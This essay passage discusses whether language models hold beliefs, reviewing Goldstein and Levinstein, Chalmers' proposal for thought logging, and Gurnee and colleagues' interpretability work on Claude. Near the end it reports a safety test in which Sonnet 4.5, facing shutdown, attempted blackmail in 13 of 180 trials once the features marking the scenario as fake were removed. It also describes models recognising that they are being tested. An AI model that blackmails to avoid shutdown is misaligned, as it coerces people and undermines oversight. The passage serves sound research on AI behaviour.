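Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The Othello experiments show that a model's states carry information and affect its output. Work on colours, directions and places suggests that the structure of a model's states matches the structure of what they represent. For example, researchers could use linear probes to recover the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which was trained only on text.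 Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a selection process that can give a model's states functions.

Their remaining condition, taken from Fodor, is that a system should reason with its representations in familiar ways. In one of their examples, a small network learned to add numbers as we do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it memorised its training examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new sums. After much more training, it had learned a general method, which placed the numbers round a circle and added them there, and it did well on new sums too.

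They also cite a test in which Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick asked GPT-4 to judge whether various objects were mops or pencils. The maker's purpose had some effect on its answers, as it does on people's, but the object's structure and what someone did with it had a larger effect. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of such objects.

This condition matters more to belief than the others do. A thermostat's strip arguably meets the others, but the thermostat doesn't reason with anything.

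Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the objection that text alone can't connect a model with the world. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus listens in on the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It has never seen anything they talk about. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure whether the octopus could represent a catapult that one of the islanders had just invented and described in a message. But they point out that it could form hypotheses about what caused the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

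Their second question, about action, matters most to interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson, who think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus's dispositional view was that someone believes something if she is disposed to behave as if it were so.

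None of these views mentions inner tags. People successfully ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing what went on in their brains. On these views, a truth signal might help us predict what a model will do, but having the signal would not be what makes the model believe something.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models don't fail this sort of test just because they only produce text. They say that some models already controlled robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer. This might show that the model was pursuing a goal, but it is hard to rule out that it was imitating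 how people write after they have seen both sides of a bargain.

They think instability is a more serious problem. A model may respond very differently to a slightly reworded question, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so that a model wants to win at chess in one and to write a good poem in another. This explains differences between tasks, but it explains less well why a model gives different answers when two people word the same factual question differently.

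Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This may be true, but without other evidence of what the model believes, we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. A well-tested truth signal would provide such evidence, so interpretationists have a reason to care about the search for one after all.

Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation, because its activations change when a user gives it new information. If Helton is right, a model's activations might include beliefs even though the representations stored in its weights are not beliefs.

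Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have representations but that the evidence about beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They expect the question to be easier to settle on views like Fodor's and Dretske's, which take beliefs to be inner representations with the right role, since researchers can examine everything inside a model. But instability is a problem for these views too. If an inner state guides what a model does only when the prompt is worded a particular way, its role is not much like a belief's.

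### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to find whole propositions, which can be true or false, and not only the concepts that make them up. In his example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, which might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to find the model's attitude to each proposition. A model that represents lenders turning down people from some group might believe that this happens, have it as a goal, or be supposing it to see what follows.

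Chalmers therefore sets researchers a long-term challenge he calls thought logging, which is to build systems that record a model's most relevant attitudes over time. A log might record that the model judged at one moment that a program contained a bug, and at the next had the goal of hiding it. Such a log would have to distinguish active attitudes, which correspond to activations, from stored ones, which correspond to weights. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France but isn't actively judging that it is.

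Working out what a language model believes resembles a problem that philosophers posed in the 1970s. David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believed, desired and meant if we knew all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. A researcher studying a language model is closer to Lewis's position because she can observe the whole mechanism, but she has no agreed method for inferring beliefs from it.

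Chalmers wants to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, so he also allows for "generalized" propositional attitudes. These include a mouse's map-like representation of places and, plausibly, a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees and its goal that the temperature be 70. This seems sensible for his purposes, since someone who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive her may not care whether the plan is a mental state. But we could have a complete and accurate log of a model's generalized attitudes and still not know whether it believes things in the way people do.

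### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain contains many specialised processes that run mostly separately, and a few of their results reach a shared workspace where many other processes can use them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude, the family of language models made by Anthropic, which published the research. They studied access rather than belief, but wide availability was one of the differences between the belief about the bus and the state that orders adjectives.

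They started from what a model is disposed to say. Let *h* be the list of numbers that the model has computed for some word at some layer. A slight change to *h* changes the lists that the last layer produces for that word and later ones. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average effect:

J = average of ∂(last layer's list) / ∂*h*

They averaged over many positions in a thousand texts so that J would reflect how the model generally uses an activation, rather than how it uses it in one sentence. Applying J to an activation, and then the model's own final step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say, immediately or later.

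One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored high in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

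The same component could also affect different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

To check that these components were special, Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find the representation of the unspoken step, then split it into components for words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the components for words produced the appropriate new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the components for words.

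The most interesting result for belief came from passages in Spanish and other languages that never mentioned what language they were in. The researchers swapped the components for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question about the passage:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
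| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model resembles the English speaker who accepts her teacher's mistaken rule about adjectives. It answers questions as if the passage were French but continues writing in Spanish. One might say that it believes the passage is French and has a separate skill that this belief doesn't affect. But someone who identifies beliefs with dispositions to act could say there is no simple answer to what it believes, because some of its dispositions fit French and others fit Spanish.

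In these experiments, the widely available state has two features of belief that the other lacks. It serves several tasks, and the model draws conclusions from it. But a model can keep something available without taking anything about it to be true. For example, Gurnee and colleagues also told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" had the highest score in several layers.

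The method also treats the available content as a "bag of concepts", as Gurnee and colleagues put it. It might show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active without showing how they fit together, the limitation that worried Chalmers. Gurnee and colleagues add that the method picks out only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary and captures the model's workspace incompletely. They don't claim that models have the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experiences. Showing that a system has representations or beliefs doesn't settle whether it is conscious, the separate question behind Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on this research, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

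Some of the safety tests come closer to showing that a model takes something to be true. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic, the highest-scoring words included "fake", "false" and "fraud", and the model ignored the results in its reply. The scores alone don't show that the model ignored the results because it had tagged them as false.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's emails, from which it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" had high scores as the model read. In 180 trials it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it said that it was in a test. After the researchers removed the components for a list of words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model said this in 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

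It is natural to say that the model believed the emails were fake, and that this belief helped keep it from blackmail. The belief can't have been the only cause, since the model usually still refused on ethical grounds. The state seems to have affected both what the model said and what it did, much as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. But removing more than twenty components at once might have had other effects, and a high score for "fake" could reflect a suspicion as easily as a judgement. One could test this further by giving the model other decisions in the same office. If it believes the emails are fake, it should also see no need to warn the executive that someone has read them, and it should change its mind about both decisions if it gets good evidence that the emails are real.
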